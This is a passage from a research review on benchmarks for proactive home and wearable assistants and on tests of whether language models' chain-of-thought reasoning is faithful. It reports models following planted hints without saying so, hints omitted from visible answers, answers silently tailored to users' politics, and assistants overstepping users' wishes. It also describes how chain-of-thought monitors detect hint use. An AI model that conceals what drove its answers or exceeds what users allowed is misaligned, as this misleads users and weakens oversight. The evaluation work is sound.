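Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built 1,360 simulated episodes for *OmniSmartHome* and recorded another 272 in real rooms, where five people acted out the requests. In a simulated episode, the assistant receives a picture of a room with a person in it and a recording of the request that preserves the direction of each sound. It can query and operate the simulated devices, but before finishing it must declare which device the user meant.

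In the "Turn that off" episodes, the assistant has to identify the device the user is pointing at, declare it and switch it off. Grounding accuracy measures whether the assistant declared the right device. Goal accuracy measures whether the device ended up in the intended state, which the simulator records. A model judge grades the episodes that require an answer in words.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, had the best results of the 16 models tested, with 85.6% for grounding and 73.4% for goals. People reached 94.8% and 82.3%, so even a careful person would fall well short of 100% on goals. The gap between people and the model depended heavily on how the user indicated the device:

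| How the user indicates the device | Example | Grounding, people | Grounding, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typical error in four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming it | "air conditioner in dad's room" | 97.8% | 95.3% | (not analysed) |
| Pointing | "Turn that off" | 97.3% | 76.4% | Picking the device nearest the user's hand or body |
| Sound | "Silence that humming noise" | 93.1% | 97.6% | Guessing from the type of sound without checking which devices are on |
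| Direction | "the light on my right" | 93.4% | 87.5% | Confusing left and right when the user faces the camera |
| Identity | "the AC in my room" | 91.7% | 72.4% | Not looking up which room belongs to the speaker |

The model was nearly as good as people when the user named the device, and better than people at tracing sounds, so its trouble with pointing and identity seems to come from misreading the scene. The other models seem to have relied on shortcuts. In about half of their errors on pointing gestures, they chose the device closest to the user. One attributed a refrigerator's alarm to the microwave, apparently because microwaves often beep. Three of the four failed more than 70% of the direction episodes in which the user faced the camera, because the user's right is then on the left of the picture.

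The pointing scores may still be too high, because the easy pointing scenes contain only one candidate device and a model can pass them while ignoring the hand. Other episodes are harder to pass by luck. In a quarter of the simulated ones, the request is impossible because the device doesn't exist, can't do what the user wants or has a conflicting schedule. The assistant must recognise the problem and explain it, so an assistant that acts on every request fails these episodes.

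*SMH-Bench* (2026) gives the assistant text instead of pictures and sound, but its homes are much bigger, with up to 31 rooms and 135 devices. One of its 1,100 tasks is to turn on all fans and air conditioners in rooms where the humidity is above 60%, except in the hallway, so the assistant must first find the humid rooms. A program then compares the home with the intended result. Any sequence of actions that leads to the right state is accepted, but the task fails if any device outside the request has changed. For example, an assistant that lit every lamp in the house for someone reading in an armchair would fail, even though the reader would have enough light.

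Gemini 3.1 Pro again came first, completing 85.2% of tasks when it had to look up the state of the home itself. It completed 94% of simple commands but only 64% of automations, such as a rule that turns on the staircase lights when a sensor detects motion. The main results include no human score, so it's unclear how many of the remaining tasks a careful person would get right.

Scores for context awareness also depended on how the model received its context, so they reflect the model's tools as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, handled 61.3% of ambiguous requests when given a summary of the whole home at the start, and 91.3% when it could query the devices step by step. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, querying lowered the score on automations from 65.3% to 49.3%.

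The error analysis suggests that the total score may not measure context awareness alone. It covers one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose most common failure was to leave out or garble a required field in its output, which an assistant can do even when it understands the home perfectly well. When the model looked things up for itself, it also often made too many queries. When it worked from the summary, it often acted where it should have asked a question. Only acting without asking is clearly a misjudgment of the situation, but all three errors lower the total in the same way.

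*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant monitoring a home can notice that something is wrong without being asked. Some of the 4,400 samples are snapshots of 62 devices, and an abnormal snapshot might show the heater on while the air conditioner is cooling. Others are sequences averaging 400 events, where the fault appears only over time, as when a humidifier runs but the humidity keeps falling. Each sequence comes with a short description of the household, such as a night-shift worker or a family on holiday, because the same events can be normal in one home and alarming in another. The team made the abnormal samples by slightly editing normal ones, so a model can't recognise them by their general style.

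An assistant that detects a fault should also identify the devices involved. SmartBench scores this by dividing the number of devices that appear in both the assistant's list and the correct list by the number that appear in either. If the heater and the air conditioner are in conflict and the assistant names the heater and a lamp, it scores 1/3. The best averages were 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences, and models often named devices that were working normally.

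### What the wearer sees and is about to do

Smart glasses put the camera on the user's head, so the picture swings from side to side when the wearer looks around, even if they are walking in a straight line. *SAW-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of the wearer in such conditions. It has 786 videos from Ray-Ban Meta glasses and 2,071 questions in six tasks, about such things as where the wearer is, what route they took and whether they could perform some action. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026) focuses on objects that may affect the wearer's passage. An assistant that can't answer such questions is unlikely to give useful directions, but answering them doesn't show that it can identify what the wearer wants.

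*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAGIBench, a benchmark for inferring what someone wearing camera glasses wants. For the benchmark, 348 people acted out scripts while wearing the glasses, producing 3,477 recordings totalling 29 hours. In one script, the participant drops an object into a recycling bin and then faces a different kind of object, such as a piece of styrofoam. The participant never asks for anything, but the researchers know the correct inference is that they want to look up whether styrofoam can be recycled, because they wrote that goal into the script.

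Each recording also comes with audio, the contents of seven simulated phone apps and a history of the same person's earlier recordings. Usually only some of this is relevant. For example, a participant who has just finished using an exercise machine may want a stretching routine, but the assistant can infer this only from the history, which shows that the same person asked for one after a run. Models did better when given the relevant kinds of information and only slightly worse when given irrelevant kinds, which is good evidence that the items depend on context.

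People chose the right goal from four options 93% of the time, and the best model 84%. When models had to state the goal in their own words, they produced relevant goals only 55% of the time, according to a model judge. In the multiple-choice test, the assistant can infer from the options what help might be useful, but a real user provides no such list. Veerabadran and colleagues also gave every recording a goal, so the benchmark can't measure whether an assistant would stay silent when the wearer wants nothing.

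*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes situations that call for an assistant's help and situations that don't. Annotators described moments from their daily lives, including what they saw and heard and any phone notifications, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each called for help. In one example, the user reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left, and the assistant should look up the next one without being asked. The annotators wrote 200 samples, which language models expanded to 1,000. Researchers score whether the assistant correctly decides to help and whether it picks the right tools, such as a bus timetable or a calendar.

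The best of the small models trained for this task correctly decided whether to help in 89.4% of samples. It missed a need in 1.3% and offered unnecessary help in 9.1%, so most of its errors were unnecessary offers. Another model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 87.4% to 80.6% accuracy without information about the user's preferences and habits. There is no human score for comparison, and the correct answers are the annotators' opinions of when help would be welcome.

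Longer tasks require the assistant to track progress. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers cooking, tea-making and assembly tasks, using 1,089 annotated samples from public videos and 20 new recordings averaging about five and a half minutes. The assistant has to identify the current step, judge how far along the user is and decide whether to display advice. On the public videos, it was right about the step in 93.6% of samples, progress within the step in 77.2% and whether to help in 86.9%. Progress is hard to judge because opposite actions, such as tilting a cup to pour and lifting it afterwards, can look much the same in a single frame.

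For the new recordings, the participants watched their own videos and marked the periods when they had needed help. Xu and colleagues then scored each piece of advice by how early it came. If the user needs help from time s to time e, and the assistant gives advice for the correct step at time t within that period, the score is

e^−((t − s) / (e − s)).

Advice scores 0 if it is for the wrong step or comes outside the period when the user needs help. If that period lasts 20 seconds, immediate advice scores 1, advice after 5 seconds scores 0.78, and advice at the last moment scores 0.37. One of the other systems decided correctly whether to help at 68.4% of moments but had a timeliness score of 0.33, largely because it identified the step correctly less than a third of the time. Pro²Assist scored up to 2.29 times as high as the systems it was compared with.

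The formula assumes that earlier is always better within the period. That is reasonable when water is about to boil over, but in other cases a user may want a few seconds to work something out.

### Accuracy when help is rarely needed

Most of the time, people don't need help from an assistant. Suppose a household assistant decides whether to speak at 1,000 moments, about one for each minute of a waking day, and its user needs help at 50 of them. The assistant speaks 80 times and is right 40 of those times.

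Recall is the share of needed help that the assistant provides, here 40 / 50 = 80%. Precision is the share of its interventions that the user needed, here 40 / 80 = 50%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. The assistant was right to speak at 40 moments and right to stay silent at 910, so its accuracy is 950 / 1,000 = 95%. An assistant that never speaks would also have 95% accuracy, because it would be right at all 950 moments when the user needed no help.

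The false-alarm rate can also mislead. Dividing the 40 unnecessary interruptions by the 950 moments when the user needed nothing gives only 4.2%, but the user was still interrupted needlessly 40 times in a day. In Horvitz's threshold example, an unwanted interruption loses 3 points and welcome help gains 1. With those values, the user would be 80 points worse off than with a silent assistant.

Methods with similar accuracy can also make opposite errors. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of instructing Llama 3.1 8B without extra training. One got 67.6% of decisions right, offering unnecessary help in 30.6% of samples and missing a need in 1.7%. Another got 69.9% right, offering unnecessary help in 2.3% and missing a need in 27.8%. These error percentages are shares of all samples, so they aren't directly comparable with false-alarm rates, which are calculated only from samples where no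 help was needed.

Benchmarks usually contain far more moments that call for action than daily life does, and this inflates precision. In SmartBench, half of the samples are abnormal. GPT-5 detected 68.9% of abnormal snapshots and raised a false alarm on 5.5% of normal ones. Gemini 3 Pro detected 85.2% and raised a false alarm on 29.7%. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were almost identical at 79.0% and 79.3%. If these rates stayed the same in homes where faults were rarer, precision would change as follows:

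| Share of snapshots that are abnormal | Precision, GPT-5 | Precision, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in SmartBench | 93% | 74% |
| 5% | 40% | 13% |
| 1% | 11% | 3% |

At 1%, GPT-5 would give about eight false alarms for every real one, and Gemini 3 Pro about 35. Most people would switch off alerts that were wrong this often. Newer models may have lower false-alarm rates, but the same calculation applies to them.

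The balanced design also makes F1 easy to misread. An assistant that raised the alarm on every sample would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 66.7%. The best result on sequences, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 67.6%, only 0.9 points higher. The model raised a false alarm on 78.2% of normal sequences, a rate that Zou and colleagues recognise would make the system difficult to deploy.

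Fu and colleagues tested their cost-based thresholds on ProactiveBench. Yang and colleagues point out that this benchmark covers only activity on a desktop computer, and that the assistant replies directly without using other tools. Its labels matched the human consensus on only about 89% of sampled events, so small differences between high scores probably mean little.

### Help spread over several days

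A single recorded moment can't show whether the assistant should have done the work later. In *ProactiveBench* the clip ends after the decision, but a real assistant could prepare something overnight and mention it at breakfast. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym to test this kind of timing. It has 10 scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days. Each scenario has three simulated users who differ in how much they let the assistant do alone.

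In one case, the user needs to rebook a flight. A good assistant prepares an option while the user sleeps, asks for approval in the morning, books the flight and then returns to the work it had put off. In other cases, the user has already solved the problem and the assistant should do nothing. Because the simulated world responds to the assistant's actions, a bad decision on the second day can cause problems on the fourth.

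Oh and colleagues score three things separately. The task score, from 0 to 100, covers whether the assistant noticed what the user needed and did the work well. The timing score is the percentage of cases in which it put urgent work first and postponed work that would compete with it. The third score is how often the assistant took as much initiative as the particular user wanted, whether that meant preparing material quietly, suggesting something or acting without approval.

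They tested 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 for the task, 51.7% for timing and 52.4% for going as far as the user wanted. Every other model scored below 20% on timing, mostly because the assistants didn't postpone work that could wait. Task performance was only weakly related to good timing, with a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. More reasoning didn't fix overstepping. When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned for longer, its task score rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its trust scores levelled off.

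Model judges also rated how much the simulated users should trust each assistant. They gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for being understandable, although it misjudged how far to go in almost half of the cases. An evaluator who relied on those ratings would have missed most of the overstepping.

### What the scenes leave out

Most benchmark scenes are easier to interpret than those in a real home or street. Jung and colleagues picked camera positions with a clear view of each room. For WAGIBench, raters discarded about a fifth of the recordings, including those that were poor quality or didn't follow the script closely enough. These choices make the correct answers more reliable, but they also exclude scenes with a blocked camera or an ambiguous movement, which a real assistant would have to handle.

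In ContextAgent's main benchmark, the assistant reads written descriptions of the scene and doesn't have to interpret video or audio itself. On a smaller set of 300 samples with real video and audio, the Llama version's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 83.0%, and missed needs rose from 3% to 7%. The two sets differ in size, so this is only a rough estimate of how much performance drops when the assistant works from real recordings. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, note that tests for wearable assistants often ignore sensors that cut out, unreliable networks and devices that slow down when they overheat. Records from smart glasses in everyday use can show how much these problems matter.

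The scores also don't measure other people's privacy. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* that richer sensing increases privacy concerns for bystanders as well as wearers. OmniSmartHome's identity episodes reward an assistant for recognising the speaker by face or voice. This is useful when a child asks for the light in "my room", but the same ability would identify a visitor who never agreed to it, and neither grounding nor goal accuracy would distinguish the two cases.

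A useful intervention can still be rude. In one ContextAgent example, people are chatting about a trip outdoors, and the assistant checks the weather and the user's calendar. The benchmark scores the decision to help and the choice of tools, but not whether a voice from the user's glasses should interrupt the conversation. Zhang and colleagues propose that designers maximise usefulness within fixed limits on delay, energy, heat, privacy risk and social disruption. Developers can measure delay, energy and heat with instruments, but someone would have to ask the people present about social disruption.

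The remaining gap is that tests that score each moment separately give the tenth unnecessary interruption the same weight as the first. Xu and colleagues address repetition in the design of their assistant, which withholds advice if the user is still at the same stage of the same step. This rule cut perceived intrusiveness by more than half, but a user who is stuck also stays at the same stage and may need a second hint.

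A study by Oh and colleagues gives some evidence of how repeated mistakes affect trust. They showed 30 people written scenarios and week-long logs of an assistant's behaviour. When the assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When it went back to respecting them, trust rose by only 1.27. In one log the assistant behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again. Participants rated its final action 4.71 for appropriateness, but their trust, initially 4.43, had recovered only to 3.43. A benchmark that scored only the final action would have given the assistant nearly full marks. The participants were reading about someone else's week, so the study can't show how quickly people lose patience with an assistant that interrupts their own.

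## Explanations tested with planted hints and edited reasoning

Researchers can't look up why a language model gave an answer. In a hint test, they plant a hint, confirm that it changed the answer, and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. In other experiments, they edit the chain of thought and have the model answer again to see whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all.

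### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical version, with multiple-choice questions that have four options:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
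4. Count how many of the remaining chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is

influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Suppose an evaluator asks 500 questions and 120 answers change to the hinted option. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 48 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 48 / 120 = 40%. The other 380 questions don't count, because an explanation shouldn't include a hint that had no effect.

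Some of those 120 answers may have changed by chance. If another 30 answers changed to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, then about 15 answers probably changed to each option by chance. Removing 15 from the denominator raises the rate to 48 / 105 = 46%. Random changes are a bigger problem when the hint points to the right answer, because a second attempt often succeeds without help. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions with no hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time.

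The evaluation in *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem in three ways. Its hints point to wrong answers, it uses only questions that the model gets right without a hint, and the questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the order of the options. These features changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

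Young adapted all six kinds of hint used by Chen and colleagues: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model gave a particular answer in an earlier conversation, a visual pattern, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, a leak from the automated grader, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. Young tested each kind on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 questions. The visual pattern changed few answers. The other five kinds of hint influenced the model's answer in 10,276 cases.

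With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful, and two models of the same size, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

A model with a higher acknowledgment rate can still leave more influences unacknowledged, because the rate doesn't account for how often hints change its answers. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3%, far above Seed-1.6-Flash's, but hints changed 1,308 of its answers and only 612 of Seed's. That leaves about 415 unacknowledged influences for Qwen and 369 for Seed on the same set of questions. Someone relying on the answers would care about these totals as well as the rate.

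In 2025, Anthropic suggested in system cards for its new models that the test had stopped working. According to one card, Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models and in some settings "essentially not at all". *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contradicts this. A human designed the experiments and an automated system ran them on 30 models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both since superseded. Every model still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them especially often and rarely mentioned them. However, for these and other recent closed models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out mentions of a hint that were in the full text.

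All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after the replication excluded questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. Young describes an even larger difference in a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The usual test uses wrong hints, so it probably overestimates how often an assistant would credit a user whose suggestion was right.

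### One set of traces, three classifiers

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the 39% from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have been updated between the two studies. Part of the difference may also come from the last step of the test, deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns, then sent any trace without a match to three language models for a vote. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the hint as either a reason for the answer or only a passing mention. The classifiers produced overall faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, respectively.

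| Model | Patterns only | Patterns plus vote (rank of 12) | Claude Sonnet 4 (rank of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

The choice of classifier changes which model looks most faithful. The comparison between Qwen and Seed also no longer holds under the vote, which gives Qwen about 14 unacknowledged influences instead of 415, and Seed about 385.

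The classifiers disagreed most about traces with expert-opinion hints. The vote rated 97.3% of these traces faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 53.9% faithful. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, which is barely above chance agreement. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the vote accepted the trace and Sonnet rejected it. For hints about the grader, the rates were much closer, at 80.6% and 77.7%, with a kappa of 0.42.

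Young illustrates the problem with a trace in which the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that it "also" arrives at B. The pattern search marks the trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet marks it as unfaithful because the model attributes its answer to the chemistry and doesn't acknowledge that the answer depended on the hint.

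Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's reading seems better for a user who wants to know why the assistant chose B. The model chose a different answer until it saw the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A mention may be enough for a user who only needs warning that a hint was present. But Sonnet sometimes accepted vague phrases, such as a reference to the "expected format", as acknowledging an answer key in the metadata, so its verdicts aren't ground truth either. The study shows that the rates depend on the classifier, but not which classifier is most accurate, because nobody labelled a sample of the traces by hand. Young recommends reporting a range from several classifiers, along with the exact instructions given to any model judge.

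The Redwood replication had the same difficulty. Claude 3 Opus scored identical DeepSeek-R1 transcripts as much less faithful than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its result was close to the 39% from Chen and colleagues. The low figures from 2025 may therefore reflect the judge as much as the model.

Reading the text, however carefully, can't show what happened inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares a model's acknowledgment of an authority's opinion with an internal measure of how much that opinion influenced it. The correlation across 30 traces was 0.006, but the sample is too small and too selective to show that the two are unrelated.

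### What reaches the user

Many assistants write their reasoning in a separate "thinking" section that the user may never open. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the thinking and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. The study covers 10,506 influenced cases from the same experiment, this time including the visual pattern.

| Hint in the thinking | Hint in the answer | Share of cases |
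|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Mentioned | 32.4% |
| Mentioned | Omitted | 55.4% |
| Omitted | Mentioned | 0.5% |
| Omitted | Omitted | 11.8% |

The answers mentioned the hint in about a third of cases. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in its thinking in 19.6% of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, mentioned a hint, although its thinking did in 93.0% of cases.

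Models were most open about the professor's hint, which they mentioned in both their thinking and their answer in 58.8% of those cases. They were more likely to leave the hint from unauthorised access out of the answer, mentioning it only in their thinking 62.7% of the time. The prompt may explain these omissions better than concealment does, because it told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for reasons.

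The word lists also make 55.4% a rough figure. One list includes "consistent", which turns up in ordinary reasoning about any question, and such accidental matches are more likely in a thinking text thousands of tokens long than in a short answer. The search can miss paraphrases in both the thinking text and the answer.

For a personal assistant, the most common "hints" are facts about its user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the planted-hint test to such facts. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. It also receives a cue to the user's political leaning, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The cue may be an explicit summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model must infer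 the leaning. Other scenarios concern ethics, equality, scepticism and expertise.

Gema and colleagues require more than a mention. The chain of thought must state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They call the share of cue-following answers that meet this standard the verbalized commitment rate, and they combine it with the cue-following rate:

unverbalized adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment rate).

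If half of a model's answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision to follow it, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers with a cue. Unlike the usual faithfulness rate, this rate rises when a model follows cues more often without saying so.

All 15 open-weight models stated the decision 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning barely changed the gap between the two sources. Asking it to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but sometimes only because they disclosed less about cues in the user's message.

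Each preference has only two sides, so an answer can match the cue by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. A second judge model gave higher commitment rates for every model, but the main comparisons held. These results matter for adaptiveness because an assistant with access to email and memory gets much of its knowledge of the user in the form that these models acknowledged least. A user who asks about a vote may mistake an answer fitted to their politics for a neutral one.

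### Editing the reasoning

A hint test shows whether the model names one planted influence. It doesn't show whether the rest of the reasoning had any effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by intervening on the text itself. Take a model that has to work out how many lamps are usable if a shop has three boxes of 12 and five lamps are broken. It writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31. An evaluator can do four things with this reasoning:

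- **Cut it short** and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still answers 31, it may not have needed the missing steps.
- **Insert a mistake**, such as 3 × 12 = 38. If the model goes on to answer 33, the written step influenced the result.
- **Paraphrase it.** The answer should stay the same if it depends on the meaning and not on the exact wording.
- **Replace it with filler**, such as a row of dots. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning was unnecessary.

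*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes what these edits test. Cutting the reasoning tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. Neither test has a simple pass mark. For example, a model that notices the 38 is false and still answers 31 has done something useful, but the second test would count this as evidence that it ignores its reasoning.

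Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises the objection that this apparent unfaithfulness may reflect accuracy. A model that can do a sum in one step will give the same answer with or without its reasoning, so a test of whether it needs the reasoning may rate it as less faithful because it is good at arithmetic.

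Scores from such tests can also be unstable. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asked four models to solve 100 school mathematics problems with reasoning and then to give only the answer. The score is the share of chains of thought whose answer differs from the one given without reasoning. It was 0.54 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.5. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one, Claude's score rose to 0.89. But the score is an average over chains generated in the same way, so the number of chains should hardly affect it. A measurement error, such as misread short answers, seems a likelier explanation than a gain in faithfulness.

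### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, work with single sentences. A step is necessary if deleting it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model reaches the same answer from that step alone. Jia and colleagues, in their information-flow account, want the chain of thought as a whole to be sufficient. A single step, by contrast, should have low sufficiency if the model really combines several. Basu and Chakraborty's combined score is

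necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

The results on school mathematics problems include:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

Kimi has the lowest score, but it solves 96% of these problems when it reasons first and 2% when it has to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", meaning that reasoning helps a great deal but no particular step is necessary. They call reasoning "decoration" only when it doesn't improve accuracy and has no necessary steps, as when GPT-5.4 judges the sentiment of a film review. They also found that models with higher combined scores were more easily swayed by a user's opinion, so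 an answer that depends on the written steps may still be influenced by outside pressure.

A reasoning step can have low necessity only because other steps repeat it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or rewriting one step rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the others. If a chain of thought calculates 36 lamps and later checks the figure, deleting either line alone doesn't change the answer, although the answer may well depend on at least one of them. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by corrupting a step and cutting everything after it, so later steps can't correct the error.

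High sensitivity can also mislead, because many chains of thought end with a line such as "The answer is 31", which a model may just copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) removed that line and kept all the reasoning, which made a model with 3 billion parameters almost 20 times less sensitive to corruption near the end of the chain. An evaluator who left the line in might have concluded that the last steps of the calculation mattered most. The result applies to chains that end with an explicit answer, in open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

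Carefully replacing parts of the reasoning can still identify steps that don't affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* studies models that settle on an answer before they finish writing. One experiment substituted unrelated text of the same length for the step at which the model settled. On most benchmarks, this didn't measurably lower accuracy, while the same substitution elsewhere lowered it by about 2 percentage points. On a benchmark of tightly linked logical steps, however, replacing the step at which the model settled lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points.

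A chain of thought can pass one kind of test and fail the other. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that many chains marked unfaithful by the hint test are faithful by other measures, over half of them in some models. Allowing more reasoning raised the share of hints that models acknowledged to as much as 90% in some settings. Even when a model didn't mention a hint, the hint sometimes changed the answer by changing the reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to examine option B first, find an argument for it and stop there. The argument would then produce the answer, but a user reading it wouldn't learn about the professor's opinion.

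### METR's reply

METR argues that requiring models to report every influence is too strict a standard for most safety work. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. If a task is too complex for the model to do without writing things down, the important steps should appear in the text even if the model doesn't describe its motives honestly.

To test this, METR varied the difficulty of the hints. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, too hard for the model to solve unaided, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. Some hints stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out. In one, an email contains a brainteaser, and a reply mentions that adding 4 to its solution gives the target answer. METR measured each hint's difficulty by asking the model to decode it immediately, without reasoning. The three hints METR had copied from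 Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model.

METR also used a looser definition of faithfulness, under which a chain of thought passes if it either acknowledges the hint or shows every major step from the hint to the answer. For example, if a model does the hint's arithmetic correctly but writes that the numbers came from a dream, its chain of thought passes the loose definition but fails the strict one. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't decode the hint without reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the loose definition. Under the strict definition, models were not reliably faithful even on complex hints.

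A separate model read the problem and the reasoning, but not the hint, and judged whether the tested model had used one. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. This is strong evidence that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be informative. But the false-alarm rate matters when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 used a hint, only about a fifth of the detector's alarms would be correct.

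The conditions also favoured detection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many hints more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed models to use them, which may have made the models mention hints more often. The runs without hints used easier problems, so the detector may have picked up differences between the two sets of problems as well as hint use. METR acknowledges both limitations.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports further experiments that support the link between complexity and visible reasoning. It also notes that a model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it, which doesn't show how open the model would be if it could.

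METR doesn't extend its conclusion to simple behaviour. It says the chain of thought may be quite unfaithful, and the influence undetectable, when a model gives sycophantic answers or uses protected characteristics to screen job applicants. Much of what a personal assistant does is similarly simple. Choosing the first lamp on a list or leaning towards the user's politics requires no written calculation, so the reasoning may contain no trace of it.

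## Explanations tested for consistency and for predicting behaviour

A hint test can only check an influence that a researcher planted. Most of an assistant's explanations cite other things, such as distance, price or a rule it follows. Researchers can test these explanations by looking for contradictions, or by using them to predict what the model will do on a new input and then running the model on that input.

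### Asking again

The simplest consistency test asks about the same choice more than once, in the same or different words, and compares the reasons. If the household assistant explains a single choice of lamp first by distance and then by the colour of the bulb, at least one of its answers is incomplete. Camburu and colleagues showed in 2019 that a trivial change to the prompt could make a model produce two directly contradictory explanations, as Hase and Potts (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

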